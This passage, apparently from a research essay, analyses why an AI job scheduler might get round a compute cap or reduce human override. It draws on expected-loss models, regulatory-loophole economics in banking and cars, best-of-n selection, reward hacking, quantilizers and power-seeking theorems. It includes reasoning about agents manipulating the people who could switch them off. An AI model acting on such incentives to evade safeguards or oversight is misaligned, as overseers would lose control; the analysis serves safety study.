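The formula also shows that a designer could make the attempt less attractive with a louder alarm, a harder target or a looser cap. If the company allowed 36 hours, removing the cap would gain only 16 and failing would lose 84, so the scheduler would need a success rate above 88%. This assumes that the change lasts one day. If it lasts longer, the gain repeats each day but the agent has to make the change only once, so a longer horizon lowers the required success rate.

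### Human override as a cost

The effect of a person's power to stop a system is harder to quantify than the effect of a cap, because no single number describes what that person will do. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) proposes treating this power as an expected loss. Let X* be how well the agent expects to achieve its goal if nobody intervenes, v the probability that somebody does, and L the expected loss if so. The agent can then expect X* − vL. If a manager stops the scheduler's work on 5% of days, and each stop loses that day's 64, the expected loss is 3.2 a day. Since X* − vL falls as v rises, an agent with almost any goal would do better if people were less likely to intervene.

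Clark attaches several conditions to this. The goal must take time, and the agent must need to keep running with the same goal until it is achieved. The goal's definition must not require people to be alive and well. The comparison also holds fixed the harm each intervention does and what people supply to the agent, such as electricity and hardware. Most importantly, the agent must treat its goal as settled, meaning it doesn't think an intervention could tell it anything about its goal or correct a mistake in pursuing it.

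Under these conditions, Clark calls the claim nearly analytic, meaning close to true by definition. That is fair, and it moves the dispute to whether real systems meet the conditions. If the manager's stops prevent more loss from faulty schedules than they cause by interrupting work, the expected loss becomes a gain and the scheduler has reason to keep the manager. Clark accepts a similar result from earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent unsure of its own goal can benefit from an off switch because a person's decision to use it is evidence that continuing would be bad. Clark still conjectures that agents usually have settled goals, but concedes that present evidence is against this.

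Even a settled agent has to compare its options. It can comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge or remove their power. Clark measures each option against compliance as

qΔ − c − p(d′ − d),

where q is the chance of success, Δ the expected loss recovered, c the cost of trying, and p the chance of provoking an intervention that would not otherwise have happened. The last bracket is the loss from that intervention, d′, less the loss the agent already expected, d. Removing people altogether also means losing what they supply. If that is worth more than d, removal is worse than compliance even when it is free and certain to work.

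In the scheduler's case, a campaign that halved the manager's stops would recover 1.6 a day. With an 80% chance of success, the expected gain is 1.28. If discovery would end the day's work, the scheduler would lose 60.8 compared with what it expected, so a 2.1% chance of discovery is enough to cancel the gain, even if the campaign itself uses no resources. The scheduler has an incentive to reduce oversight, as the argument implies it must, but the incentive is too weak to justify much risk.

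Clark admits that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". Where no worthwhile action is available, the expected loss is "a regret, not a plan". People seldom have reason to stop a well-behaved agent, so v is close to zero and the agent has almost nothing to recover. Clark adds that hardware failures and rival agents also impose losses on nearly any goal, and that human override may not cause the largest loss.

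The paper extends Omohundro's argument to goals that include human welfare. An agent that wants people to flourish can't achieve this by killing them, but it might manipulate the few who are able to switch it off. If its goal simply adds up everyone's welfare and counts only the harm to the people manipulated, the deduction is tiny. Clark puts the staff of the leading AI laboratories and their regulators at roughly 20,000 out of 8.1 billion people. If the most the agent could achieve equals the whole population's welfare, wiping out all the welfare of those 20,000 would remove about 2.5 millionths of the goal's value. The deduction would be far larger if the goal counted the loss of control over AI as a harm to everybody. In terms of the four conditions, a score can include human welfare and still fail to penalize circumvention enough.

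Clark also tested whether language models would reach the argument's conclusion from its premises. Clark gave eight models from eight developers a description of an agent with a settled goal and a standing human override, written without the paper's vocabulary, and asked each model to work out what follows. Under three criteria fixed in advance, an answer had to state that possible intervention lowers the agent's expected success, justify this without relying on what the goal is, and conclude that the agent has reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging.

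In a pilot with one answer from each of eight models, none passed. The second criterion required the answer to state explicitly that the goal's content did not matter, and none did. Five models inferred the incentive. The other three did not, because the description put the override outside the agent's control, and they took this to mean that the agent could not act on it.

Clark then separated people's ability to intervene, which the agent could not change, from their likelihood of intervening, which it might. The second criterion now required only that the reasoning not depend on the goal. The new protocol, also fixed in advance, called for ten answers from each of eight models, and 79 of the 80 arrived. Six models met all three criteria in most of their answers, the minimum Clark had set for success. The incentive appeared in 60 of the 79 answers. One of the two models that fell short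 often hedged when stating the incentive, and technical failures truncated several answers from the other. Under a more lenient reading of the hedged answers, all eight models meet the standard. An Anthropic model wrote the description and scored every answer, so the exact count depends on one judge.

The models' training data probably included the idea, because instrumental convergence has been in print since 2008. Eleven answers used terms from that literature, such as "off-switch", and the reasoning of seven of the eight models was hidden. The result is therefore better evidence that models can state the argument when given its premises than that they would discover it on their own. Clark does not take it as evidence of any deployed system's goals. The models were answering a question about an imaginary agent and had no goal at stake or override to act on.

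## Regulated firms that paid to get round a rule

We can calculate the job scheduler's shadow price from the formula for its score, but outsiders don't know the formula for a bank's or a carmaker's profits. Economists have therefore inferred what a rule costs such firms from what the firms spent to avoid it. Their studies also record which firms looked for a way around the rule.

### Inferring a price from a loophole

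Suppose the job scheduler can rent outside machines that the counting program does not count, for 0.5 an hour more than its own machines cost. At the cap of 16 hours, the next hour of work is worth about 1.5 after ordinary costs, so the scheduler rents. Each further hour is worth less, and the scheduler stops at about 44 hours, when the next one is worth only 0.5. Someone who saw only the bills could conclude that one more permitted hour would be worth 0.5, because it would replace a rented one.

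Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, applied this reasoning to carmakers. A profit-seeking firm uses a costly loophole until the cost of using it slightly more (its marginal cost) equals the marginal benefit of a looser rule. If the firm also complies in genuine ways, it will equalize the marginal costs of the two, because otherwise it could save money by doing more of the cheaper one and less of the other. Outsiders can observe the loophole's marginal cost, so they can use it to infer the marginal cost of genuine compliance, which they can't observe directly.

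The inference works only if the firm uses the loophole without using it up. Otherwise the loophole's cost gives only a limit on what the rule costs the firm, an upper limit if the firm ignores the loophole and a lower limit if it has exhausted it. The method also assumes that firms maximize profit, so its results are not evidence that they do. It measures the rule's cost only while the loophole is open. Without the outside machines, another permitted hour would be worth 1.5 to the scheduler, three times the value inferred from its bills.

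### Carmakers and the flexible-fuel credit

American fuel-economy standards set a minimum average mileage for each company's new cars and another for its light trucks. The law gives extra credit for flexible-fuel vehicles, which can run on petrol or E85, a fuel that is 85% ethanol, by counting their mileage as far higher than it is on the road. According to the Mackinac Center, a think tank, Anderson and Sallee found that carmakers could add this capability cheaply. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reported that the credit could raise a manufacturer's average by at most 1.2 miles per gallon.

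*Fuel Economy Performance With and Without AMFA* (2012) lists official averages with and without the credit. In 2003, Ford's and General Motors' light trucks each averaged 20.1 miles per gallon, below the standard of 20.7. With the credit, both reached 21.3, the most the limit on the credit allowed. Nissan, whose trucks averaged 21.9, took no credit. Two years later its average had fallen to 20.9, and it took the credit too. These figures are consistent with firms using a loophole when they need it to meet the rule, although DaimlerChrysler took a full mile per gallon of credit in 2003 when its trucks already met the standard, averaging 21.2.

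Anderson and Sallee estimated that tightening the standard by one mile per gallon would cost carmakers $9 to $27 per vehicle. An earlier version of the study (Anderson and Sallee, 2009) estimated that domestic carmakers would lose $8 to $28 in profit, and compared this with the fine for missing the standard, $55 per vehicle for each mile per gallon. The estimates are far below the fine, which should cap the cost of complying because a firm facing a higher cost would do better to pay the fine.

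Jacobsen (2012), in *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, pointed out that carmakers had not taken full advantage of this very cheap loophole. One explanation is that petrol was expensive in those years, so customers wanted efficient cars anyway and the standard hardly restricted carmakers. Another is that decision-makers inside the firms were not maximizing profits. Jacobsen studied the late 1990s, when petrol was cheap, and found that the standards substantially affected what firms did. The cost of complying with a rule can therefore change a great deal while its wording stays the same, much as the scheduler's cap restricts nothing on a quiet day.

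### Banks and their conduits

Regulators require banks to fund a minimum share of their assets with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied how banks reduced this requirement before the 2007–2009 financial crisis. The banks used conduits, separate companies that bought loans and securities with money borrowed usually for 30 days or less. By July 2007, conduits had borrowed $1.3 trillion this way.

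The sponsoring bank usually promised to repay the conduit's lenders if they stopped renewing their loans. If the promise also covered defaults on the conduit's assets, regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned the assets itself. If it covered only a shortage of willing lenders, American regulators required no capital before 2004 and a tenth as much from then on. Banks made the second kind of promise, called a liquidity guarantee, but defined default so that the loans almost always came due before the assets counted as in default. The banks kept nearly all the risk while avoiding at least 90% of the capital charge. When lenders withdrew in August 2007, the banks fully repaid everyone covered by a liquidity guarantee. Acharya and colleagues estimate that commercial banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion on conduit assets.

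They followed 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006 to find out which used the loophole most. After allowing for size, profitability and other characteristics, they found that banks with less equity as a share of total assets gave more liquidity guarantees. A typical (one standard deviation) rise in the equity share went with a fall in guarantees equal to about 10% of the bank's equity. On average, guarantees equalled 25% of equity.

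To test whether such banks liked conduits for some other reason, Acharya and colleagues ran the same comparison on guarantees that covered defaults, which are almost identical but save no capital, and found no link with equity. They also report that Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for a bank's own, and that banks there sponsored no conduits. These comparisons are stronger evidence that banks were seeking slack in the rule than any estimate of its price, because they do not assume the banks were maximizing profit.

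Regulators' official capital ratio only weakly predicted conduit use. Acharya and colleagues had expected this, because a bank that successfully gets round a capital requirement will still report a healthy ratio. Anyone who checks an AI system using the same quantity its safeguard measures would face the same difficulty.

Kisin and Manela (2016), in *The shadow cost of bank capital requirements*, used the conduits to estimate the price of the rule. Let α be the extra cost of financing a dollar of assets through a conduit, and K the improvement in the official ratio for each dollar moved. A bank that uses conduits for only some of its assets must be indifferent about moving one dollar more, so the price of the rule is λ = α/K. They calculated K from each bank's accounts and took α to be the after-tax difference between the interest rate on conduits' 30-day borrowing and the rate on ordinary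 borrowing by financial firms.

In a presentation of their work, Kisin and Manela (2015) found that 18 of more than 2,500 American bank holding companies used the loophole. Their capital averaged 9% of risk-weighted assets, compared with 13.3% for the rest, so they were closer to the minimum. They were also about 100 times larger than the average company. On average they kept only 1% to 3% of their assets in conduits.

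| Effect of raising the required core capital ratio by one percentage point | Lost profit per year |
|---|---|
| All participating banks | $220 million |
| Average participating bank | $14 million |
| Citibank | $51 million |
| JPMorgan Chase | $48 million |
| FNB Omaha | $0.4 million |

The average bank's loss was about 0.4% of its profits. The interest-rate gap might miss some of the cost of using conduits, so Kisin and Manela also calculated an upper bound with a deliberately inflated measure. The upper bound was about $1 billion a year for all the banks together.

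These sums look too small to explain why banks fought higher requirements so hard. In an article about the study for a Harvard Law School website, Manela suggested that the price may be low because the rule was ineffective. Under one set of assumptions, regulators would have had to raise the official requirement by ten percentage points to raise banks' true capital by one. Similarly, the cap on the scheduler with rented machines has a low price because the scheduler has a cheap way round it, and the price would rise if someone closed that route. So a low price measured while a loophole is open is poor evidence that a safeguard puts little pressure on the system.

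### What banks did when the rules tightened

If the nearest unblocked strategy argument is right, a firm whose loophole closes will move to the most similar strategy still permitted. The conduits are a partial test of this prediction. The energy company Enron had hidden its debts in similar vehicles, and after it collapsed, the body that sets American accounting standards decided that sponsors must put conduits on their balance sheets. Its January 2003 directive threatened to make it harder for sponsoring banks to pass a second capital test, which compared a bank's capital with its total assets.

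The new rule exempted a conduit if someone other than the bank bought its *expected loss*, which is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default occurs. Defaults had been so rare that this came to about 0.1% of a conduit's assets. On a conduit with $10 billion of assets, a bank could sell notes covering the first $10 million or so of losses and remain exposed to much larger losses. Acharya and colleagues cite research that identified 13 banks that restructured conduits to avoid the rule. Citibank restructured two, with $93 billion of borrowing between them, and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet. The banks left the assets and guarantees much as they were, but changed the one feature that the rule used to decide who bore the risk.

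The test is imperfect because the rules were also changing in the banks' favour. Conduit borrowing stopped growing from late 2001, when the accounting review began, until late 2004. In July 2004, bank regulators made the lower capital charge permanent, and growth resumed. We can't tell how much the notes alone would have achieved. *Market Discipline and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Chen, 2022) reports that regulators announced the end of the exemption in January 2010. The market had collapsed in 2007, so by 2010 there was much less activity to divert.

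A later change allows a cleaner comparison, although it tightened a requirement rather than closing a loophole. New international standards began to raise capital requirements for American banks in 2015 but left other companies in the same groups, such as consumer lenders and brokers, without formal requirements. Cetorelli and Kundu (2026), in *Regulatory Arbitrage Within the Firm*, found that banks in these groups built up 5 to 8 percentage points more spare capital than comparable standalone banks. The groups' total capital did not change. They had moved money out of the unregulated companies, which then had less capital and shifted into riskier lending.

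Cetorelli and Kundu used the year each group's home state had allowed banks to expand across state lines, decades earlier, to separate the effect of having such affiliates from other differences between groups. Groups from states that allowed this earlier had more time to acquire affiliates, and their banks gained more capital after 2015. Groups whose affiliates had little capital to spare relied more on outside investors. This fits the second condition for circumvention, that a way round must be available at an acceptable cost. The tighter rule still had some effect. In a simulated crisis, rescuing the affiliates would use up about 8% of the banks' extra capital in a typical group, but 71% in the most exposed groups.

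### Firms that left loopholes unused

Most banks never set up a conduit. Conduits had high fixed costs, which for a small bank could exceed any possible saving. *Why Don't All Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage?* (Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2015) examines why some banks use a loophole and others don't when size is no obstacle. It studies trust preferred securities, a loophole open to almost every American bank holding company from 1996 to 2010. Regulators counted these securities as capital, up to a limit, although they worked much like debt.

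Hundreds of the 857 companies in the sample never issued these securities. Those that did tended to have less capital to spare, and the companies that used conduits issued them too. A bank with capital to spare could take on more debt openly and did not need the loophole. Many of the banks that abstained therefore had little to gain, so their abstention is not evidence that firms resist profitable loopholes.

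Boyson and colleagues also found that loophole use was more common at banks where managers owned more of the bank. If managers used loopholes to take risks with other people's money, it should have been rarer there. This suggests that circumvention can come from serving the owners' goal well, and that making an agent more faithful to a goal would not by itself stop it.

Investors can penalize banks for risks that the regulator's measure misses. Chen found that conduit sponsors lost market value when their conduits' borrowing became so short-term that losses were likely to stay with the bank. Sponsors also held 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points more core capital than the similar banks Chen matched them with, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that the weakest banks use loopholes most. Acharya and colleagues measured capital differently and included European banks, which may explain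 part of the difference between their results and Chen's.

These studies are weaker evidence on whether a search will discover an obscure way round. The flexible-fuel credit was written into law, regulators had approved trust preferred securities by name, and the credit-rating agency Moody's described the capital savings from conduits in a published guide, so the firms only had to decide whether to use them. Banks had to devise the guarantees that avoided the definition of default and the notes that sold off the expected loss, so those are better examples of search.

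The firms in these studies mostly used exemptions that were legal at the time, and none disabled its regulator. Congress had created the flexible-fuel credit to encourage the production of flexible-fuel vehicles. Banks also tried to influence the requirements themselves, and Manela describes their opposition to higher requirements as fierce and successful.

Open violation was rarer and depended on more than the fine. Jacobsen found that some carmakers regularly missed the fuel-economy standard and paid the fine, while Ford, General Motors and Chrysler complied. In Jacobsen's model, breaking the rule also brings legal trouble, a worse public image and a loss of political influence. These consequences would be worse for a domestic carmaker that may one day need the government's help than for a foreign maker of fast cars. A scheduling program that breaks a rule faces only the penalties its designers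 have built into its score or its surroundings.

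## Why a larger search puts rare kinds of plan at the top

The loopholes that carmakers and banks used were mostly public knowledge, but a plan search has to generate a way around a safeguard before it can choose one. Such plans may be a tiny fraction of its candidates. A larger search will generate more of them, but also more of everything else, so it isn't obvious that it should be more likely to choose one. That depends on how their scores compare with those of other plans at the very top of the range.

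### The best of n candidates

In best-of-n sampling, a search draws n candidate plans independently from a proposal distribution, which gives the probability of generating each plan, and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 candidates then scores 2.5 on average, the best of 10,000 scores 3.9, and the best of a million scores 4.9. Increasing the number of candidates 10,000-fold, from 100 to a million, slightly less than doubles the expected best score.

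The best score grows slowly with the size of the search because high scores are rare. The share of plans above a score s falls roughly as e^(−s²/2), and the best of n candidates tends to lie near the score that one plan in n exceeds. Setting e^(−s²/2) equal to 1/n gives s ≈ √(2 ln n). For 10,000 candidates this is 4.3, which is somewhat too high because the approximation leaves out smaller terms. A larger search therefore raises the best score only a little, but it reaches scores that a small search almost never finds, and the mix of plans at those scores can be quite different.

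### A search with two kinds of plan

Suppose that one plan in 10,000, a share chosen only for illustration, circumvents a safeguard. Ordinary plans have scores distributed as N(0,1). Plans that circumvent the safeguard have scores distributed as N(3,1), so they average 3 points higher with the same spread.

| Score above | How often a candidate scores this high | Share of such candidates that circumvent |
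|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1 in 710 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 1 in 21,000 | 33% |
| 5 | 1 in 390,000 | 89% |

A person who read a few hundred candidates would probably find no circumventions. Even among plans that score above 2, fewer than 1% are circumventions, but among those that score above 5, almost 90% are.

The chance that the winner is a circumvention rises with the size of the search:

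| Candidates | Chance that the best one circumvents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 91% |

With 10,000 candidates, the search has a 63% chance of generating at least one circumvention, but usually an ordinary plan still beats it. A developer who tested this system with 100 candidates per decision and then released it with a million would have seen circumvention in fewer than one test in 100. The goal, the safeguard and the available plans would have been the same in the test and the release.

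### When the share rises

To see what drives this, let ε be the share of circumventions among all candidates. Let f_c(s) and f_o(s) be the densities of circumventing and ordinary plans at score s, meaning how thickly each kind's scores are concentrated there. The odds that a plan with score s is a circumvention are

odds(s) = ε/(1 − ε) × f_c(s)/f_o(s).

In the example, the density ratio f_c/f_o is e^(3s − 4.5), so each extra point of score multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20. The odds are far below even at low scores and reach even at a score of 4.57.

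These odds do not depend on how many candidates the search generates. A larger search only raises the winner's score, so it makes the winner more likely to be a circumvention if the density ratio rises with the score. If the ratio is flat, the size of the search makes no difference. For example, when both kinds of plan have scores distributed as N(0,1), the ratio is 1 everywhere, and the winner is a circumvention one time in 10,000 however large the search is. If the ratio falls with the score, a larger search makes a circumvention less likely to win. When circumventions score N(−1,1) and other plans score N(0,1), only about one in 1.1 million of the plans scoring above 4 is a circumvention, and the share falls towards zero as the search grows and the winning score rises.

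The size of the advantage matters a great deal. If circumventions averaged 1 point more than ordinary plans instead of 3, they would still eventually become the majority of top-scoring plans, but they would make up only 1.1% of plans above 5. They would reach even odds only at a score that fewer than one in 10²¹ candidates reach, and no search will generate that many. A rising ratio also doesn't guarantee that a rare kind of plan will become the majority. If the ratio levels off at 100, a kind of plan that starts at one in 10,000 can never make up more than about 1% of winners.

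Circumventions can reach the top despite a lower average score if their scores are spread widely enough. Suppose most attempts to stop the job scheduler's counting program set off the alarm, but a few score very high. Such plans might average −1 with a standard deviation of 2. They would make up 2% of plans above 4, 32% above 5 and 96% above 6. Only one candidate in 41 million would score above 6, so a small search would rarely choose one of these plans, while a very large search usually would.

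The effect is most extreme when a constraint is binding. On the scheduler's busy day, no schedule that respects the cap can score more than 64. If the scheduler's forecasts are accurate, every candidate with a predicted score above 64 gets around the cap, and the search will choose one if it generates any. If one candidate in 10,000 does this, a search with 30,000 candidates has a 95% chance of finding one. The effect is weaker under the normal curves, because they allow an ordinary plan to reach any score if the search is large enough.

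### The optimizer's curse

These calculations assume the scores are accurate, but a search ranks plans by forecasts, which contain errors. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose three investments are each worth 0, and an analyst estimates the value of each with an error that follows N(0,1). The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that investment gets 0.85 less than estimated on average. With 30 investments, the expected disappointment is about 2.

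The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. In a correction to the original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values of the three options are 1 apart and at 0.21 when they are 2 apart. The original had given 0.22 and 0.05. Analysts who relied on the original figures would have thought that modest differences between options nearly removed the problem.

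The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the typical value for options of its kind, and to move less reliable estimates further. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a correction of this type for experiments selected because their results looked good. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term "optimizer's curse" to Smith and Winkler.

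If all the scores are equally unreliable and all the plans are of one kind, the correction shrinks every score in the same proportion, and the same plan still scores highest. The correction changes the choice only when some kinds of plan are harder to forecast than others. Plans that get around a safeguard may well be harder to forecast, because a model of the world built from ordinary working days contains little about what happens after someone stops the counting program.

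The circumventions described earlier have scores that average −1 with a standard deviation of 2. If three-quarters of the variance comes from forecasting errors, while forecasts for ordinary plans are exact, a circumvention with a predicted score of 6 is worth only 0.75 on average. The search would still choose it over an ordinary plan that is certain to be worth 5. A search can therefore get round a safeguard even when doing so does not serve its own goal. This makes it less reassuring that the scheduler needs a 68% chance of success before stopping the counter is worthwhile, because the scheduler acts on its estimate of that chance, and a large search favours plans whose estimates are too high.

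### Errors with heavy tails

The damage from these errors depends on how often very large ones occur. Suppose a plan's score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the expected true value of plans scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If X is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve, and V has a much lighter tail, this expected value falls back to the average for all plans, so very strong selection ends up no better than picking a plan at random.

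Suppose the true value V follows N(0,1) and the chance of an error larger than s is 1/s³. The chance of a true value above 10 is about 1 in 10²³, while the chance of an error above 10 is 1 in 1,000, so nearly every plan that scores above 10 does so because of error. In a plan search, a heavy-tailed error could come from a simulator flaw that produces absurdly high scores, like the flaws that evolutionary searches have exploited.

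Kwa and colleagues also proved the opposite result for errors with a light enough tail. In that case, if true values have no upper limit, the expected true value of the plans above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. Both results assume that the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice.

They also looked at scores from real reward models, which are programs, usually language models themselves, that rate responses. Two reward models scored 30,000 sequences of random text, and one of them also scored 16,000 sequences that a chat model wrote. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one set was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't establish it, because a sample of 30,000 is weak evidence of what a search of a billion would find. The larger of the two reward models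 was also small by present standards.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes a method that estimates the shape of the upper tail of the scores for each prompt. The method behaves more like best-of-n when the tail is light, and is more cautious when the tail is heavy, spreading its choice more widely. It did better than several fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and tests of human preference. The scores run from 0 to 1, so "heavy" has a different meaning here and describes a prompt for which many responses score near the maximum, where the score no longer separates good responses from bad ones.

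### What happens when language models take the best of n

The idea that selection can go too far has been familiar in this field for several years. According to Kwa and colleagues, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "overoptimization" for cases where pursuing a flawed score eventually makes the true result worse. More recent work gives conditions under which this happens.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bounded how far the response that best-of-n selects can fall short of a good one. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the bound for scores between 0 and 1 is

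C/n + δ√n,

where C is larger when the model seldom generates good responses, and δ is the typical size of the scoring error. The first term falls as n grows, since a larger sample is more likely to contain something good. The second term rises, since a larger sample is also more likely to contain something that the score badly overrates. With δ = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 for 100 responses and 1 for 10,000, which is the whole range of the score. These numbers show only how fast the risk grows, but Huang and colleagues also proved that for some problems the loss really does grow at about this rate.

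They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As they sampled more answers, accuracy rose and then fell, while the score of the selected answer remained high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on the same problems. Huang and colleagues' remedy is to choose at random among the answers that score above a threshold, with each answer's probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. In their tests, accuracy under this rule did not decline as they sampled more.

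Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that as n grows under best-of-n, the expected true value either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Designers can therefore find the best value of n fairly easily if they have a sample of responses whose true value they know. This requirement is a serious limitation for circumventions, because a sample of ordinary size would probably not contain any.

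The closest match to the two-group example comes from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the top-scoring correct answer and the top-scoring incorrect one. If both groups' scores are normal, the means (μ) decide the contest when n is small, and the standard deviations (σ) decide it when n is large. When correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the larger spread, the incorrect side catches up at about

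n* = exp[(μ_correct − μ_incorrect)² / 2(σ_incorrect − σ_correct)²].

If correct answers average 1 point more and the two spreads are 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3,000. If the second spread is 1.5, n* is 7. This simple version leaves out how common each group is, which would matter a lot for a kind of plan as rare as one in 10,000.

Yano and colleagues had six reward models score answers to mathematics and programming problems, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had the higher average score, but incorrect ones often had the larger spread, so at large n an incorrect answer can get the top score. Accuracy often improved slowly, levelled off or fell as n grew, although a perfect judge choosing from the same answers would have kept improving. They also devised a rule that estimates n* from the scores alone and stops sampling there, which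 helped on problems where accuracy would otherwise have declined.

Training a model on a score has a similar effect to selecting its outputs. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that answered questions about charts was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Training multiplied its reward by 4.7 but its accuracy by only 1.1. Across several reward designs, outputs whose reward had risen were more likely than outputs in general to exploit the reward.

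None of these experiments involved a safeguard, but they are good evidence that with real scoring programs the top of a ranking can contain a different mix from the middle. They don't show whether the density ratio for circumventions rises with the score, which will vary from one system to another. The binding cap gives a reason to expect that the ratio will often rise, but only for plans that still score higher after their costs and penalties are subtracted.

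### Limits on how far selection can go

Best-of-n can make a plan at most n times as likely as it was under the proposal distribution, whatever the scores, because a plan can win only if it is among the n candidates. This limit follows from a formula for each plan's probability of winning, derived by Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In the two-group example, a search with 100 candidates can return a circumvention at most 1% of the time, close to the actual rate of 0.7%. At 10,000 candidates, the limit reaches 100% and gives no protection.

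Researchers often measure the effect of selection in another way, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the factor by which selection changes each plan's probability and averages its logarithm over the winning plans. Let u be the fraction of plans that a given plan beats. Selection multiplies that plan's probability by n·u^(n−1), and the average of ln u for a winner is −1/n, so the divergence is

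ln n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 3.6 for 100 candidates, 8.2 for 10,000 and 12.8 for a million. Many papers gave the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit. It is close to the true divergence when the search rarely generates the same plan twice. If only two plans are possible and they are equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with the number of candidates. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same limit in a different way, along with limits for other measures of distance.

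The divergence is a poor guide to rare plans because it is an average. Best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.6 and returns a circumvention at most 1% of the time. Another system with the same divergence could return one 47% of the time if all of its divergence came from making circumventions more likely. Developers who train language models commonly penalize this divergence to keep the model near its starting point. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero by producing an extremely high-scoring output a tiny fraction of the time.

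Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a selection rule that limits how often a rare kind of plan is chosen, however large the search. A *quantilizer* ranks plans by score, takes the top fraction q of the proposal distribution and picks from it at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. A kind of plan with base share ε can make up at most ε/q of that fraction, even if every plan of that kind ranks in it. If circumventions have a base share of one in 10,000, picking from the top 10% gives one at most 0.1% of the time, and picking from the top 1% gives one at most 1% of the time. The same reasoning limits harm in general. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), picking from the top 1% has at most 100 times the expected harm of picking from the proposal distribution itself.

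The company could therefore let its scheduler generate a million candidates and pick at random from the best 10,000, and the limit would remain about 1%. But in the two-group example, a plan from the top 1% scores only 2.7 on average, compared with more than 4.9 for the best of a million. A score of 2.7 is barely better than the best of 100, so most of the computing behind the larger search would be wasted.

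The protection depends on how rare circumvention is in the proposal distribution. If that distribution comes from records of human staff who got round the cap on one working day in 100, every plan in the top 1% could do the same. Repetition also weakens the protection. A scheduler that circumvents the cap on 1% of days, independently, has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in a year. A search that works in rounds, like the planner that Maes and colleagues ran, applies the factor 1/q in each round. That planner keeps the best tenth, so for a kind of plan with a base share of one in 10,000, the limit on its share reaches 100% after four rounds. MIRI notes that Taylor found quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

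Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined the assumptions behind the guarantee, which holds when the score may leave out harms of any size but only a limited amount of good. A plan with large hidden benefits breaks the guarantee, because the quantilizer might miss it. If hidden harms are limited and hidden benefits are not, either copying the demonstrations or choosing the highest-scoring plan has a better guarantee than anything in between.

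Carey also tried the method in three games, each with a score that differed from the real aim. In the pinball game, a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. A system trained to maximize the score gamed it in all three games, and the quantilizers achieved the real aim better than that system did. Picking from the top 1% clearly improved on simple imitation of human players for a hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only one of the three to which the guarantee applied. The quantilizers had to learn from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games, so they only approximated the rule that Taylor's theorem describes.

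## Theorems on power and options, applied to removing a restriction

In the example with two kinds of plan, a larger search chose more circumventions because they were assumed to score higher on average. Several theorems are attempts to derive such an advantage from the structure of an agent's environment. They show that for most of the goals an agent could have, the best plan keeps more options open. A safeguard takes options away, so for most goals the best plan would seem to include removing it. A much simpler argument leads to the same conclusion in some cases, but only if removing the safeguard takes no effort or resources and changes nothing else.

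### What Turner and colleagues proved

The main result, from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), applies to Markov decision processes, the model that developers also use to train agents under safety limits. The environment has a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns each one a number. Turner and colleagues kept the environment fixed and asked which actions are best as the reward function varies.

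In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a state the agent can never leave. The other two lead to rooms on the left and right, each with two further states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one and must leave the other immediately.

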